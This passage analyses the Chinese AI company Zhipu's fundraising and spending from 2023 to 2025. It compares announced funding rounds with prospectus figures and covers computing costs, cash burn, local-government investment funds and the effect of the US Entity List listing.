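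The 3 billion yuan announced in December 2024 may be Zhipu's total for the year, though this is an inference. The 2.5 billion yuan reported in October 2023 was also a total for the year so far, and the accounts for each year come within 2% of the reported figure. If the December figure is an annual total, about 1.065 billion yuan of it came from series B5, at a valuation of 12 billion yuan. Ant Group, the largest investor in that series, could be one of the unnamed strategic investors.

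B5 and the two December series total 2,987 million yuan, excluding about 294 million yuan of B5 that was already in the 2023 accounts. With that amount included, the total is well over 3 billion yuan.

Alternatively, Zhipu may have counted money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The December series and Tianchuang's note total 2,052 million yuan, so the other 948 million would have had to be promised money. Investors put in 2,325 million yuan over the next six months, which is more than enough, but some of those deals were still unsigned on 17 December.

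The 3 billion yuan seems somewhat more likely to be an annual total, because that explanation doesn't assume any unsigned commitments. But it fits badly with the reported valuation of over 20 billion yuan, and there were so many funding series that some combination could add up to nearly 3 billion by chance. Under either explanation, Zhipu had raised only about 2 billion yuan at the 20 billion valuation by the end of 2024. The December investors had paid in full, since shareholders owed the company nothing for their shares at the end of the year.

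### Where the money went

Most of Zhipu's research and development spending in 2024 went on computing. According to the brokerage 广发证券 (GF Securities), computing services cost about 1.55 billion yuan of the 2.1954 billion total, and research staff cost about 320 million. The table gives the main costs in millions of yuan, with the brokerage's figures for computing and staff rounded.

| | 2023 | 2024 | First half 2025 |
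|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 |
| – computing services | 310 | 1,550 | 1,150 |
| – research staff | 140 | 320 | 270 |
| Selling and marketing | 101.2 | 387.5 | 208.6 |
| General and administrative | 66.3 | 133.6 | 185.2 |
| Loss | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 |
| Cash used in operations | 648.0 | 2,244.9 | 1,327.2 |

Zhipu spent five times as much on computing for research in 2024 as in 2023. Its spending on sales and marketing nearly quadrupled and exceeded its revenue for the year. The company attributes this increase to a bigger sales team and more advertising.

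Zhipu's loss of 2,958.0 million yuan was larger than the cash it used, mainly because the loss includes growth in the debt to investors and 270.3 million yuan of equipment depreciation. Zhipu also invested 170 million yuan in associated companies and funds in 2024, so not all of its spending was on its own models.

The money from the December series came too late to pay for most of that year's research, so spending in the first half of 2025 better shows what it bought. Computing took about 72% of the research budget in that period, an even larger share than in 2024. At the end of June 2025, Zhipu owed suppliers 495.3 million yuan for computing services, up from 269.5 million six months earlier. It would have used up its cash faster if it had paid these bills sooner.

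#### How long 3 billion yuan would last

Zhipu was running short of cash when it began raising money in September 2024. It had 932.1 million yuan at the end of June, less than its operations had used in the first half of the year. They used another 1,250.2 million in the second half, so without new financing the company would probably have run out before the end of the year. It finished 2024 with 2,268.2 million yuan.

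Three billion yuan would last Zhipu about 15 months at its average 2024 cash burn rate of 194.5 million yuan a month, or about nine months at the 327.3 million a month it averaged in the first half of 2025.

The second rate exaggerates how fast Zhipu was spending. It counts money placed in wealth management products, which are investments sold by banks and other financial firms, as cash burn. Zhipu bought 500 million yuan of these in the first half of 2025 and still had that money. Without those purchases, the burn rate was about 244 million yuan a month. At that rate, 3 billion yuan would last about a year, and the 1,922 million from the December series would last about eight months.

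#### Money for particular places

The prospectus confirms that most of the money in the Daxing and Haihe funds was public. A guidance fund controlled by Daxing district provided 99.9% of the Daxing fund. Companies controlled by Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, held about two-thirds of the Haihe fund, although a privately controlled firm was its general partner.

Zhipu also seems to have moved much of the two funds' money to subsidiaries. The parent company's investments in its subsidiaries rose from 94.3 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 710.0 million a year later and 1,194.1 million by June 2025. The total increase of about 1.1 billion is close to the 1.25 billion combined registered capital of the subsidiaries Zhipu had set up in Beijing and Tianjin shortly before the funds invested.

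The subsidiaries' cash also rose, from about 12 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 660 million at the end of 2024 and 1,086 million in June 2025, when they held over 40% of the group's cash. These figures cover all of Zhipu's subsidiaries, so they don't show whether the Beijing and Tianjin ones held most of it. If they did, and the local funds had attached conditions, Zhipu may have been less free to spend its cash than the group total suggests.

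### The US Entity List

On 16 January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. They now need a licence to obtain certain goods, software and technology covered by US export rules.

Zhipu said in its listing document that it had not relied on any such items between 2022 and June 2025. Its directors concluded, and its sanctions lawyers agreed, that the restrictions had done no material harm and would do none in the near future, provided the United States did not widen them.

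The accounts partly support this view. Zhipu's spending on computing kept rising, and its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than four times that of a year earlier. Investors were also still willing to fund the company after the US decision. Within about three weeks, Zhipu had signed agreements for three convertible notes of 100 million yuan each, with Xiarui Investments, a Zhuhai government fund and Lenovo Venture Capital.

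But Zhipu rents much of its computing from other companies, so its statement may be little evidence of whether those suppliers depend on American chips. If chips ran short, the suppliers could raise their prices or offer Zhipu less capacity. Zhipu's own equipment purchases fell to 12.7 million yuan in the first half of 2025, from 98.4 million a year earlier. The Entity List may have contributed to that drop, but purchases had already fallen from 506.8 million yuan in 2023 to 126.0 million in 2024, as Zhipu's spending on computing services rose sharply.

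### More city money in 2025

After the December round, Zhipu kept raising money from local governments. Caixin Global reported that state funds in Beijing, Chengdu, Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested early in 2025. In March, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including two Hangzhou state companies. Zhuhai Huafa Group, a state-owned investment company, added 500 million yuan. In July, Caixin Global reported an investment of $140 million, about 1 billion yuan, from Shanghai state funds.

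The prospectus allows a comparison with what Zhipu received. The Hangzhou and Chengdu amounts in the last column are inferred from the size of the funds' stakes.

| City | Reported | Recorded by May 2025 (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Over 1 billion yuan, with other investors | 350 |
| Zhuhai | 500 million yuan | 500 |
| Chengdu | Amount not given | 300 |
| Shanghai | $140 million | 500 |

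The Zhuhai figures match. Zhuhai's fund lent Zhipu 100 million yuan through the January note and agreed on 17 March to lend another 400 million, and both notes became shares in May. The Hangzhou figure is harder to compare because Caixin Global's total includes other investors. Excluding the notes, investors paid 1,125 million yuan for shares in series B6-3, the part of the fundraising that probably included both Hangzhou and Chengdu, so "more than 1 billion" could be the total for all the investors in that series.

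As with the December announcement, the sum reported for the Shanghai investment was larger than the amount paid for new shares. A fund backed almost entirely by companies under the Pudong district government paid 500 million yuan, about half the reported sum. Zhipu issued no more shares until its listing, so it did not receive the other half as payment for new shares before then. The reported sum may have been a commitment that the Shanghai investors planned to pay in instalments.

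The four cities' funds supplied about 1,650 million of the 2,455 million yuan in the 2025 part of series B6, or two-thirds, a smaller share than local funds had supplied in December. On 14 April, before it issued these funds their shares, Zhipu formally began preparing for a stock market listing. They therefore had a clearer prospect of selling their shares one day than the December investors had had.

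It is less clear what each city expected in return. Caixin Global reports that the Zhuhai money was for developing Zhipu's GLM models, which doesn't explain what Zhuhai would gain. The cities may have hoped for local offices, jobs or computing projects, as Beijing's Daxing district and Tianjin probably did. They may have wanted a financial return instead or as well.

### The total since 2019

Caproasia's *China Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI Raised $140 Million* put Zhipu's total fundraising since its founding at $1.5 billion, or about 10.7 billion yuan. The prospectus gives 8.3642 billion yuan, including 20.4 million yuan in intellectual property. Adding up announced sums would tend to give a higher total like Caproasia's, and half of the Shanghai investment alone could account for about 500 million yuan of the difference.

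The prospectus groups the share sales into eight rounds, but there are 14 if each numbered part of series B5 and B6 counts separately. A higher count in the press does not necessarily mean that the prospectus omits a round.

Zhipu states that, shortly before its listing, it had used about 58% of the 8,364.2 million yuan. That seems low, because its operations and equipment purchases had already used about 4,965 million yuan, or 59%, by June 2025, and it kept spending for another six months. Bank loans may have paid for some of the later costs.

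At the end of October 2025, Zhipu had 8,943.1 million yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank facilities it could still draw on. Most of this was probably credit from banks, because its cash and short-term investments had come to only about 3.1 billion yuan in June and it had sold no new shares since.
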